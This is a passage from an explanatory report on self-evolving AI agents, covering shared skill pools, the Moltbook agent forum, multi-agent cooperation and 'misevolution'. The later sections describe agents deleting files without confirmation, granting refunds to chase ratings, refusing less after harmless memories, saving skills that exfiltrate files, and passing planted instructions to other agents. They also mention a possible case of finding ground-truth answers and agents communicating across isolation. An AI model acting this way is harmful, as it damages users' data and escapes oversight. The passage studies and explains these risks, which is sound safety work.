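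4. *Night-time validation.* SkillClaw runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, using computers that are idle overnight. A model compares the outcomes and accepts the new version if it performs better.
5. *Synchronisation.* Every agent receives the accepted skills for the next day.

The evolver's instructions favour small edits. They tell it to keep the parts of a skill that successful sessions support, and to distinguish failures caused by a faulty skill from those where the agent ignored correct advice. For example, if a skill gives the right network address but the agent guessed another one, the evolver should leave the address alone.

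The users don't have to do anything and don't see the changes. Some companies already follow a similar cycle, except that people decide when to update a skill, while in SkillClaw the evolver decides. At BetterFutureLabs, according to Jones, engineers update a shared code-review skill when a review reveals a recurring problem that the skill missed.

Ma and colleagues simulated six days of use with eight users. The tasks came from WildClawBench, a set of 60 tasks in six categories, and the researchers reported results for four of the categories. The scores rose in all four:

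| Task category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain in percentage points | When the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | After night 1, with a revised skill |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | After night 1, with a new skill; after night 3, with no new skill |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | After night 1, with a new skill |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | After night 4, with no new skill |

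The evolver improved results in the social category by turning a skill for summarising workplace messages into a strict sequence of steps, and in search by adding a check that an input file exists before the agent tries to read it. In the safety category, SkillClaw accepted new instructions for handling failed uploads and copying code projects on the first three nights, but the score stayed at 24%. It rose to 32% only after the fourth night, when SkillClaw retested the same skills and got a better result.

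The second rise in search, from 30.00% to 34.55%, has the same explanation. Repeated tests of an unchanged set of skills can produce different scores because the model's output varies. These rises therefore don't show that the skills improved on those nights. The gain of 6.33 points in social interaction also calls for caution, because a retest alone produced a change at least as large in the safety category.

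Gains were clearer in a smaller test, where one round of revision raised the average score on three custom tasks from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as the required location and format. The score on a task that involved interpreting deadlines rose by only 6.9 points. These results fit the researchers' view that shared skills help most when an agent lacks specific procedural knowledge.

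### Can a shared pool get worse?

Ma and colleagues claim that the skills in use cannot degrade over time because SkillClaw accepts only improvements. Let q(s) be the true success rate of skill s across all the tasks that users will bring to it, and let m(s) be the rate that the validator measures in one night. SkillClaw replaces s with a new version s′ when

m(s′) > m(s).

The claim requires q(s′) ≥ q(s), which doesn't follow. Suppose the old version succeeds on 60% of tasks and the new one on 50%, and the validator runs each version once on five tasks. The worse version then has a 26% chance of getting the higher score. Over many nights, a system that tests candidates this way would accept some harmful changes.

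More runs would reduce this kind of error, but the claim would still depend on the validator's tasks, which come from the previous day's sessions. A revision could fix Monday's problem but break a procedure that someone needs only at the end of the month. Two skills that work separately might also give conflicting instructions when an agent loads both.

Another weakness is that the simulation used the same model, Qwen3-Max, to carry out the tasks, revise the skills and run the validation. If the model doesn't recognise a certain mistake, it could make that mistake, write it into a skill and then approve the result.

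In one of the paper's examples, the task was to write a program that detects objects in images. The revised skill included an instruction to search nearby folders when files seemed to be missing, and the agent found a file called gt_boxes.json. In this field, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", meaning the correct answers. The file may have been a legitimate input, but if it contained the answers, the validator could have rewarded a skill for finding them, and SkillClaw would have sent that skill to every user.

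A pool of shared skills can get worse even if nobody changes it, for example when an online service changes the format it accepts and a skill still describes the old one. SkillClaw's validation is better evidence than EvoMap's self-written tests because it runs both the old and revised versions of a skill on real tasks. This makes the pool less likely to get worse, but a bad revision can still pass, and every agent then receives it the next morning.

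### Moltbook and techniques in posts

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes how an agent joins. Its owner sends it a link to a skill with instructions to download several files, register an account, and add a recurring task to its schedule. The task is to fetch a file from Moltbook's website at intervals of four hours or more and follow the instructions in it. The site's owner, or anyone who broke into the site, could therefore change what the agents do by editing that file.

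Willison found useful techniques among the posts. One agent explained how it could now control an Android phone remotely, and linked to a setup guide. A person had installed the skill and connected the phone, but another agent could read the guide and suggest the same setup to its owner.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) analysed 28,683 forum posts by agents and found that posts about procedures attracted more engagement than others. One skill tutorial had 74,000 comments. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) describes chains of posts that built on one another without a coordinator. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents, so a technique from the forum could affect that work. However, a comment doesn't prove that the agent that wrote it changed its own files. To show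 that it adopted a technique, someone would have to compare its configuration or behaviour before and after it read the post.

It is also uncertain how much of this activity came from agents acting alone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). The news site 404 Media found that people could post under any agent's name. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation, but the study did not check that every account belonged to an agent.

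Li tried to separate the two by timing. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a value above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were unclear. None of the six sensational trends he investigated, such as the agents' invented religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

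Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after a security breach, and every agent then needed its owner's help to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is a partial check, but it fits the idea that accounts with irregular timing had more attentive owners.

The 15.3% is a rough estimate and could be too low. As Li notes, an agent wakes, reads the forum and decides whether to post. If it posts with the same probability p each time it wakes, the coefficient of variation for the intervals between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes would have a coefficient of about 0.71 and count as unclear, even if nobody ever prompted it. But regular timing doesn't prove that an agent chose what to write, because its owner can schedule advertisements.

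*When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that Moltbook's agents are not fully autonomous, because people write the files that determine their beliefs, personality and posting habits. This reasonably describes how the agents start, but OpenClaw agents can edit those files, so their owners' original instructions may not remain the only influence. The evidence suggests that Moltbook is a mixture of scheduled agents, human prompting and spam, and that the autonomous share is more than a small minority, though it is impossible to state exactly.

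Agents can also communicate where nobody intended them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared messages and files.

### How well agents work with peers

Agents can exchange messages without being good at learning from one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending a clear request and getting a clear answer, but struggle to treat each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and habits.

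In one experiment, Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings, built tools and came to specialise in different types of flaw. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. The difference can't be credited to cooperation alone, because the group also processed about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text processed.

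Cooperation was harder when one agent's work depended on another's. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together, and all the groups produced bad games. Agents with older Claude models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents with Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of their work, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents with Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, both shared files extensively and completed most of their changes.

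Similar agents may also have little to teach each other. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

An agent must judge a peer's advice before adopting it, and two further experiments tested how well agents do this. In the first, an agent made decisions from the reports of four others, one of which sometimes lied. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent. In the second, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents found the right answer in about 85% of cases and groups of other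 Claude models in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Agents can thus err by trusting an unreliable peer or by ignoring one that knows something important.

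## How much do these changes alter what an agent can do?

Changes to an agent's configuration can raise or lower its benchmark scores considerably, even when the model stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search raised scores on one benchmark from 20% to 50%. But agents that repeatedly rewrote their skills without testing them lost about 15 percentage points on average.

These scores measure programming, office work and similar tasks, so they are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network. A better file editor might help with attacks as well as repairs, but a higher repair score does not show how much it would help with attacks.

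### Sharing improvements within a group

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent learns only from its parent's record, so a useful tool invented in one branch of the search does not reach the others. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, removed this isolation. Their system repeats four steps:

1. *Selection.* It chooses two parents from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that perform well and solve unusual combinations of tasks.
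2. *Shared experience.* For each parent, it collects the changes made to its code so far, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. Both parents receive both sets of records.
3. *Reflection.* A language model studies the shared records and proposes changes to each parent's workflow, tools or prompts.
4. *Code changes.* Each parent writes the proposals into its own code, which produces two new agents. The system tests them and archives those that run and can do basic programming.

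To measure novelty, the system compares which test tasks the agents solve. If agent i solves a tasks, agent j solves b tasks, and c of these are the same, the distance between them is

d(i, j) = 1 − c / √(a × b)

The distance is 0 if they solve exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have none in common. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. The system then ranks the archive by

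score(i) = performance(i) × √novelty(i)

For example, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20, so it ranks above an agent that solves 60% but has a novelty of 0.09, which scores 0.18.

Weng and colleagues compared this group search with an isolated search in which each agent saw only its own records. Each search produced 60 agents for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot. The best agent from the group search solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for the isolated search. On Polyglot, the group search's best agent scored 88.3%, against 68.3% for the isolated search.

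The group search raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 71.0%, but only part of that rise came from new code. Two-thirds of the way through, the researchers replaced Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the code and attempted the tasks, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both searches switched models at the same point, so the switch does not explain the gap between them. The researchers also ran the starting agent and the best agent with several other GPT and Claude models. The best agent scored higher with each one, so part of the improvement came from the harness.

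Sharing seems to have helped by combining tool improvements from different branches in one agent. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool improvements that drove the gains. The best agent from the group search had eight of them, and the best from the isolated search had five. The isolated search had also discovered the other four, but in branches its best agent did not inherit from.

The size of the group's advantage over the isolated search is less certain, because the two scores may come from different sets of tasks. Agents first attempted 60 SWE-bench problems, and only the best two went on to the full set of 500. The group's 71.0% is exactly 355 out of 500, but the isolated search's 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 and no whole number out of 500. An average of several runs could also produce 56.7%.

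This search ran offline in sandboxes and cost about $13,000 per method on SWE-bench. It shows what sharing can add when a system tests every new agent. Deployed agents often share under worse conditions. On EvoMap, for example, two-thirds of the Genes had no tests.

### Growing libraries of tools and skills

An agent's performance can also change because someone else adds to its harness, for example when the operator of a tool server adds a tool. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EVOHARNESSBENCH*. They kept the model fixed and enlarged one part of the harness in stages, either the tools, the skills, or the specialist agents to which a lead agent could delegate work.

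The benchmark has 802 tasks from two existing collections. EnterpriseOps-Gym contains office workflows such as human resources and customer service, and Agents' Last Exam contains varied tasks that use specialised software. Tools, skills or specialists are added to the harness in stages, starting with the most commonly needed. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available, and the agent attempts it again at later stages. Nothing is removed from the harness, so a lasting drop in performance on old tasks suggests that the additions interfered.

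Ke and colleagues also gave each agent only what a task needed, as a comparison. The results below are for agents that used GPT-5 and kept no experience between stages:

| What grows | Tasks | Pass rate with only what the task needs | Pass rate with the full library | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 26.0% | 30.2% | 27.2 → 75.8 |
| Tools | Agents' Last Exam | 11.6% | 12.2% | 82.2 → 100.8 |
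| Skills | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 18.9% | 18.9% | 29.9 → 31.0 |
| Skills | Agents' Last Exam | 7.4% | 8.3% | 80.1 → 82.7 |
| Specialist agents | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 6.5% | 8.8% | 570 → 587 |
| Specialist agents | Agents' Last Exam | 5.3% | 4.2% | 20.0 → 30.3 |

Only the 4.2-point gain from giving the agent more tools on EnterpriseOps-Gym clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The agent apparently found uses for tools that the benchmark's designers had not marked as necessary, but it processed almost three times as many tokens. Extra skills did not change the pass rate or the cost much.

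Ke and colleagues attribute the difference between tools and skills to how agents reach them. Tools always appear among the model's possible actions, whereas the model must choose to open a skill. The agents with GPT-5 opened almost none of the available skills, so the small effect does not show that an agent can safely collect them. An agent that opened more skills might gain more or become more confused.

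A higher overall pass rate can also conceal losses on older tasks. Let P(t, i) be the pass rate at stage t on the tasks introduced at stage i, and let n(i) be the number of those tasks. With T stages in total, the benchmark measures forgetting as the average change on earlier tasks:

backward transfer = Σ n(i) × [P(T, i) − P(i, i)] / Σ n(i), for i from 1 to T − 1

A negative result means the agent now does worse on tasks from earlier stages. The paper reports this measure in relative terms, but its figures do not agree. Its opening chart shows drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for specialist agents, while its summary table shows maximum drops of 5.3%, 4.0% and 34.7%. In both, specialist agents have the largest drop. The 34.7% drop comes from Agents' Last Exam, where the lead agent passed only about 5% of the tasks, so it may reflect worse results on very few tasks.

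On the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks it could no longer solve, the lead agent more often failed to call specialists that had helped it before, which helps to explain the losses. Irrelevant new specialists were not the main problem. Similarly, the coding assistant could stop using the tool that had worked after a programmer connected twenty new ones.

### Rewriting skills without feedback

An agent can also damage a skill while trying to improve it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models skills written by experts and asked each model to find problems and improve the text. The model received only the skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, with no tasks, test results or judgements of its work. It repeated this for thirty rounds, each time starting from its previous version, and an agent built on the same model then used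 the result.

The main test was SkillsBench, a collection of 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering. Each task comes with expert-written skills and an automatic check of the result. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these skills raise pass rates by an average of 16.6 percentage points across eighteen agent configurations.

Rewriting the skills removed much of their value. The average pass rate started at 40.2% and fell by 7.1 points after one round, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty, to 25.7%. One model gained 2.3 points in the first round, but by the thirtieth all six had lost between 10.3 and 23.0 points. The rewritten skills ended up no more useful than no skill on LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, and slightly worse than no skill on medical calculations.

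Chance does not explain the decline. Guo and colleagues ran one of the models on the whole benchmark sixteen times with each version of the skills, and the model did better with the original skills every time. It completed fourteen tasks at least once with the original skill but never with the rewritten one, while the reverse was true of only two tasks.

To find out what the skills had lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. These showed what the model would write anyway, which the paper calls its prior. The researchers then mechanically split each expert skill into items such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and a language model judged which items appeared in the model's own skills and which survived rewriting. After thirty rounds, the rewritten skills kept 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten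 of the model's own skills and 23.1% of those that appeared in none.

Suppose the coding assistant has a skill for database migrations that includes instructions to make a backup and to pause the company's nightly billing job, which uses the same database. Most models would suggest the backup without help, but only someone at the company would know about the billing job. Rewriting the skill is therefore more likely to remove the instruction about the billing job, even though the agent needs it more.

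Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by putting lost items back. Restoring those outside the model's prior raised the average pass rate on SkillsBench by 8.8 points, while restoring the others raised it by 4.4. The larger gain could partly come from restoring more items, rather than only from the kind of information they contained. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the counts imply that about 2,500 items outside the prior had been lost, compared with about 1,600 others.

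In a second test, the researchers deleted one of two kinds of information from the original skills, removing the same number of words each time, and ran two of the models with the shortened skills. Deleting information that the models would not have supplied themselves lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting other information raised it by 0.6. This supports the explanation, although restoring every lost item recovered only 10.2 of the 14.6 points. Text that the models added or rearranged may account for some of the rest.

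The damage was greater when the models rewrote the rules for customer-service agents. After thirty rounds of rewriting, pass rates on airline and retail tasks fell from 64.0% to 25.6% for one model and from 72.6% to 18.9% for another. An agent could therefore lose more of its ability by tidying its standing instructions than by tidying a single skill.

Thirty rewrites without any tests are an extreme case, but most models performed worse after a single rewrite. Untested rewrites also happen in practice, since Hermes Agent edits its skills without a test by default, according to Guo and colleagues.

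### What a single success rate misses

Success rates show whether an agent finished its tasks, but not how much work it needed or whether it improved with practice. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured both by giving agents tasks in sequence and letting them keep what they learned. In one type of sequence, the agent does the same task three times and then two similar tasks, for example with a different file name or website. Its token use should fall as it learns, and the last two tasks show whether the reduction carries over to similar work.

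Five agents attempted the easy tasks in this format. The table gives the average number of tokens for each attempt, in thousands:

| Agent | First attempt | Second | Third | Similar task 1 | Similar task 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
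| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |
| Hermes Agent | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |

OpenClaw and GenericAgent had almost the same success rate, but on one task OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to OpenClaw's harness, which repeatedly sends the model long, uncompressed text, so most of it is weak evidence of learning. The change across attempts is better evidence, and GenericAgent's token use fell by 68%. Some of that saving was specific to the repeated task, since the second similar task took more than twice as many tokens as the third attempt.

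OpenClaw used many tokens, but the paper's table shows that its use fell by 41% with repetition, although the introduction claims that it barely decreased. The comparison with Codex is uneven because Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and the other agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Codex, Claude Code and Hermes also had a 15-minute limit, which may have reduced their success rates and token use.

An agent can change while its success rate stays about the same. If it already succeeds on 95% of tasks, a better method can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. Gains and losses can also cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 80% of one group of tasks and 40% of another group of the same size, and an update changes both figures to 60%. Its overall success rate is still 60%, but it is now worse for anyone who relied on it for the first group.

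Token use is also an imperfect measure, because an agent can use fewer tokens by skipping something important. The coding assistant's note about slow tests would lead it to use fewer tokens and might not affect whether it finished a simple task. To detect that change, an evaluator would have to check whether the assistant still ran the full tests.

### What decides whether a change helps

The quality of feedback is one reason the results differ so much. Group-Evolving Agents and SkillClaw tested new versions on tasks, and their scores rose. The models that rewrote skills without any results to guide them usually made the skills worse. These studies used different agents and tasks, but Ke and colleagues found a similar pattern within one study. When agents wrote their own skills, the best methods refined those skills using evidence from attempted tasks, while simpler methods could do worse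 than having no learned skills.

Learning from a limited set of tasks can still make an agent worse at others, since a rule that fixes one case may harm another. Ke and colleagues tested GEPA, a method that revises an agent's written instructions using task results. As the tool library grew on Agents' Last Exam, GEPA improved performance on earlier tasks but reduced it on newly introduced ones by a relative 28.5%.

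A useful skill has no effect if the agent does not select it or ignores its most important instructions. When GEPA learned from tasks that offered only the relevant skills, it raised the share of available skills that GPT-5 opened from almost none to 31%. Guo and colleagues avoided the selection problem by choosing one skill in advance for each task that came with several. They improved the average pass rate by 4.8 points just by marking the instructions that the model would not have written itself and asking the agent to follow them closely. An agent that must choose among hundreds of skills may not get the same benefit.

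Whether a change helps also depends on the task and the agent. In Ke and colleagues' tool experiments, storing full records of past attempts raised the pass rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym from 30.2% to 33.0% but lowered it on Agents' Last Exam from 12.2% to 7.9%. Guo and colleagues cite research in which a skill that helped one model harmed another. A skill copied from a peer may therefore make an agent worse even if it works well for the peer.

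## Does an agent stay safe as it changes?

An agent can become less safe as it learns, even if nobody attacks it and its model stays the same. A decline in safety caused by an agent's own learning or self-change is called misevolution. In experiments, agents that had learned only from harmless tasks became more willing to carry out harmful requests. Agents that had carried out harmful requests sometimes repeated the harm later, during harmless work. Agents that do only harmless work from start to finish can also learn something dangerous, but there is less evidence about them.

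### How a shortcut becomes an unsafe skill

Suppose the coding assistant's disk is full and the programmer asks the assistant to free some space. The assistant finds a folder of temporary files and deletes it without asking. The programmer loses nothing, because the computer can recreate those files in a minute. The assistant then saves a skill called "free disk space", with instructions to find and delete large files that nobody has opened for a month. A few weeks later, the programmer asks it to tidy a shared drive. The assistant loads the skill and deletes the only copy of last year's survey data.

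Nobody gave the assistant bad advice, and its first deletion did no harm. The first task didn't need a confirmation because the files were replaceable, but the skill lists the steps without that condition.

More practice might not reveal the problem. If skipping the confirmation causes harm in a share q of clean-up tasks, the chance of completing n independent tasks without any harm is

(1 − q)ⁿ

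If a skill has a 2% chance of deleting something important each time it is used, the chance of twenty uses without a deletion is about 67%. The assistant would therefore probably have twenty successes in support of a skill that will eventually delete something important. A speed comparison would even favour the unsafe version, because it never waits for an answer.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mistake with personal data. An agent wrote a tool that found personal information in customer records using a fixed list of items, such as names and phone numbers. It later reused the tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient.

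### Four routes to misevolution

Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" and looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order in which the agent carries out its steps). They found problems in all four, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

All the tested models that trained on tasks they generated themselves gave fewer safe responses afterward, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a 200-step run, safety declined gradually. Another model, trained to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided fraudulent websites. Extra safety training helped one model only slightly, raising its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

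Memory made one coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests, without any training. The agent summarised strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-bench Verified. With these strategies in its input, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

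The closest case to the clean-up example was a simulated customer-service agent. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, but it shows that one rewarded mistake can make an agent unsafe.

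Shao and colleagues also gave several models 40 sets of misleading past experiences. The models acted against the interests of users or businesses in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without memory. The researchers wrote these experiences by hand, so the result shows that models follow bad precedents, but not how often ordinary use creates them.

The tool experiments used 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could create a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. The paper's introduction gives over 76%, which is the rate for the worst model. The reported results don't include agents that did the second task without a saved tool, so they don't show whether saving tools made the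 agents less safe.

For the workflow, the researchers used a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's steps. After 20 rounds of improvement on coding tasks, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

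### Why harmless experience makes agents less cautious

Another possible explanation for the memory result was that any long addition to the input might distract a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using seven models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents first built up memories from harmless web or household tasks, then received harmful requests.

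With memories, every model carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. The increase was 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART (harmful tasks in a web browser), 2 to 7 points on Agent-SafetyBench and 3 to 12 points on household tasks. The researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful BrowserART requests at the start, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so the main cause was the content of the memories rather than the longer input.

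Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias towards acting. Memories of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed, but rarely when to refuse. In the cases they read where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, it had usually supplied a general procedure, or steps that were harmless in their original setting but dangerous in the new one. In a minority of cases, the agent had become more capable rather than less cautious. It had only learned from memory to format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed.

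The problem grew when the agent retrieved more memories at once, and further practice did not fix it. The study confirms the earlier finding about memory in more models and with a better control, though most of the increases were smaller than those in Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

### "Practice Makes Unsafe"

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse order, in which an agent first carries out harmful requests and then does harmless work. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a project so that it automatically sends a private settings file to an outside address, and to save this setup as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup on a new copy of the project. The agent follows the skill it saved and sends the file again.

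The benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 sequences of 21. Each sequence alternates between three harmful tasks and three related harmless ones until the agent has done nine of each, and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. The harmful tasks cover three patterns:

- An unsafe procedure has an ordinary name, such as "standard setup".
- An automated task handles more data, or has more access, than the legitimate version needs.
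- A procedure collects, processes and sends data, although later tasks need only the local steps.

Every task starts in a fresh container with a new conversation. Only the skills carry over, so any lasting change in behaviour must come from them.

Mao and colleagues tested learning methods that read the records of what an agent did and update its skills after every three tasks. They ran five published methods on each of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw) and also tested the method built into Hermes, making 21 combinations. All the agents used the model MiniMax-M2.7. For comparison, each agent also did the same tasks without saving any skills.

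AutoSkill learns from every session, SkillsVote from successes and EvoSkill from failures. AutoSkill also offers the agent up to five relevant skills for each task. In the experiment, carrying out a harmful request counted as a success, so EvoSkill treated a refusal as a fault to correct. A system whose feedback penalised harmful actions might produce fewer unsafe skills.

A saved skill causes harm only if the agent writes it, retrieves it later and then follows it. The agent wrote at least one unsafe skill in all 21 combinations, retrieved one in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. EvoSkill led to harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of the new-session tasks, depending on the agent. Without saved skills, the rate stayed near zero. A second AI judge found harm in 14 combinations instead of 15, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 93.6% of a sample of 450 records.

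Learning made the agents carry out more harmful requests in 17 of the 21 combinations, though it also improved their results on harmless tasks in 15. SkillClaw, the shared-skill system from Alibaba, caused almost no harm in the new session on Claude Code or OpenClaw. However, by the second judge's count, agents with its skills completed about as many harmless tasks there as agents without skills, or fewer.

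Most of the increase in harm came from the first few harmful tasks. In a separate test of two combinations, average harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no harmful tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is surprisingly high, since harm without saved skills was otherwise near zero, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

Despite the paper's title, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5% when Mao and colleagues replaced all the harmful practice tasks with harmless ones. This is the paper's closest test of the clean-up problem. But they designed the tasks around the traces that harmful requests leave behind, rather than around missing confirmations, so the 1.5% figure doesn't estimate how often harmless shortcuts become dangerous.

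### Which safeguards reduced the harm?

Mao and colleagues also developed a safeguard, SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, a model rates its risk and marks any unsafe passages. A second component can delete or narrow those passages but cannot add anything. If the repair doesn't reduce the risk, the original skill still enters the library, with its rating recorded. SafeEvolve later favours skills that are useful and low-risk, and retires those that the agent repeatedly retrieves in tasks that end in harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that a repaired skill still works on harmless tasks.

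The researchers compared these safeguards with three others on OpenClaw, using AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The results are for the new session:

| Safeguard | How it works | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Skills accumulate as usual | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Utility-only | Uses SafeEvolve's controls but judges only usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
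| SecureClaw | Audits the installation and tightens its rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | Adds safety skills, plug-ins and a separate monitor | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | Repairs, ranks and retires skills | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | Also protects useful steps | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, with 6 harmful results out of 150, but SecureClaw had only 7 and left the agent able to complete many more harmless tasks. According to the paper's abstract, SafeEvolve keeps performance within 0.4 points, but that figure is for the learning period. In the new session, performance fell by 12.7 points.

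SecureClaw seems to stop agents from acting on unsafe skills, while SafeEvolve mostly stops them from retrieving such skills. If all the harm came from retrieved unsafe skills, about 60% of the tasks in which an unprotected agent retrieved one ended in harm, compared with about 19% with SecureClaw. Combining the two safeguards might work better than using either alone, but the study did not test this.

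### From one tool result to many agents

An error in a tool's output normally affects one session. If the agent learns from it, the error can last much longer and reach other agents. In the clean-up example, this could happen in four steps:

1. *Tool result.* A web search returns an outdated help page, according to which everything in the "exports" folder is temporary.
2. *Note.* The assistant saves this in its memory as a fact and does not record the source.
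3. *Skill.* When it next revises its clean-up skill, it turns the fact into an instruction to empty the "exports" folder.
4. *Other agents.* The assistant publishes the skill, and another agent installs it on a machine where that folder contains a company's invoices.

An instruction that an attacker plants in a page or message the agent reads can take the same route. The attacker doesn't need continued access, because the agent itself stores and distributes the instruction. On EvoMap, where most shared solutions lacked meaningful tests, the fourth step could happen without any real check.

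In the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) classify such threats by the part of the agent they affect and the stage at which they enter. The parts are the model, the memory and instructions, the tools, the agent's own structure, and the group of agents it belongs to. The stages are the initial setup, the proposal of a change, its evaluation, the decision to keep it, and its later use. In the example, the error enters when the assistant proposes a note and persists once the assistant saves it. Lin, Deng and colleagues also warn of feedback loops, in which a bad memory distorts how the agent selects later memories and so lets in more bad ones.

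*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead follows one piece of information as it moves and changes. It describes each change by where the information is stored, what the agent does to it, which safety property fails, where the failure becomes visible, and how someone can respond. This approach suits the example better because the sentence about the folder wasn't malicious, but became dangerous when the assistant turned a claim into an instruction and other agents applied it to folders that the help page did not describe.

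Repair is also harder than prevention. Correcting the help page or deleting the note would leave the skill and all its copies in place. Chen and colleagues found little research on removing an unsafe influence from everything derived from it, or on checking that it doesn't return when the agent starts learning again. Without a record of where each skill came from, the programmer may not know which ones to examine.

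An agent can also skip the first three steps and install a harmful skill or tool that somebody else wrote. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, creating 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the samples. When the instructions told it to assess safety first, it refused 69.0%, but would still have accepted almost a third.

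### What happened in *Agents of Chaos*

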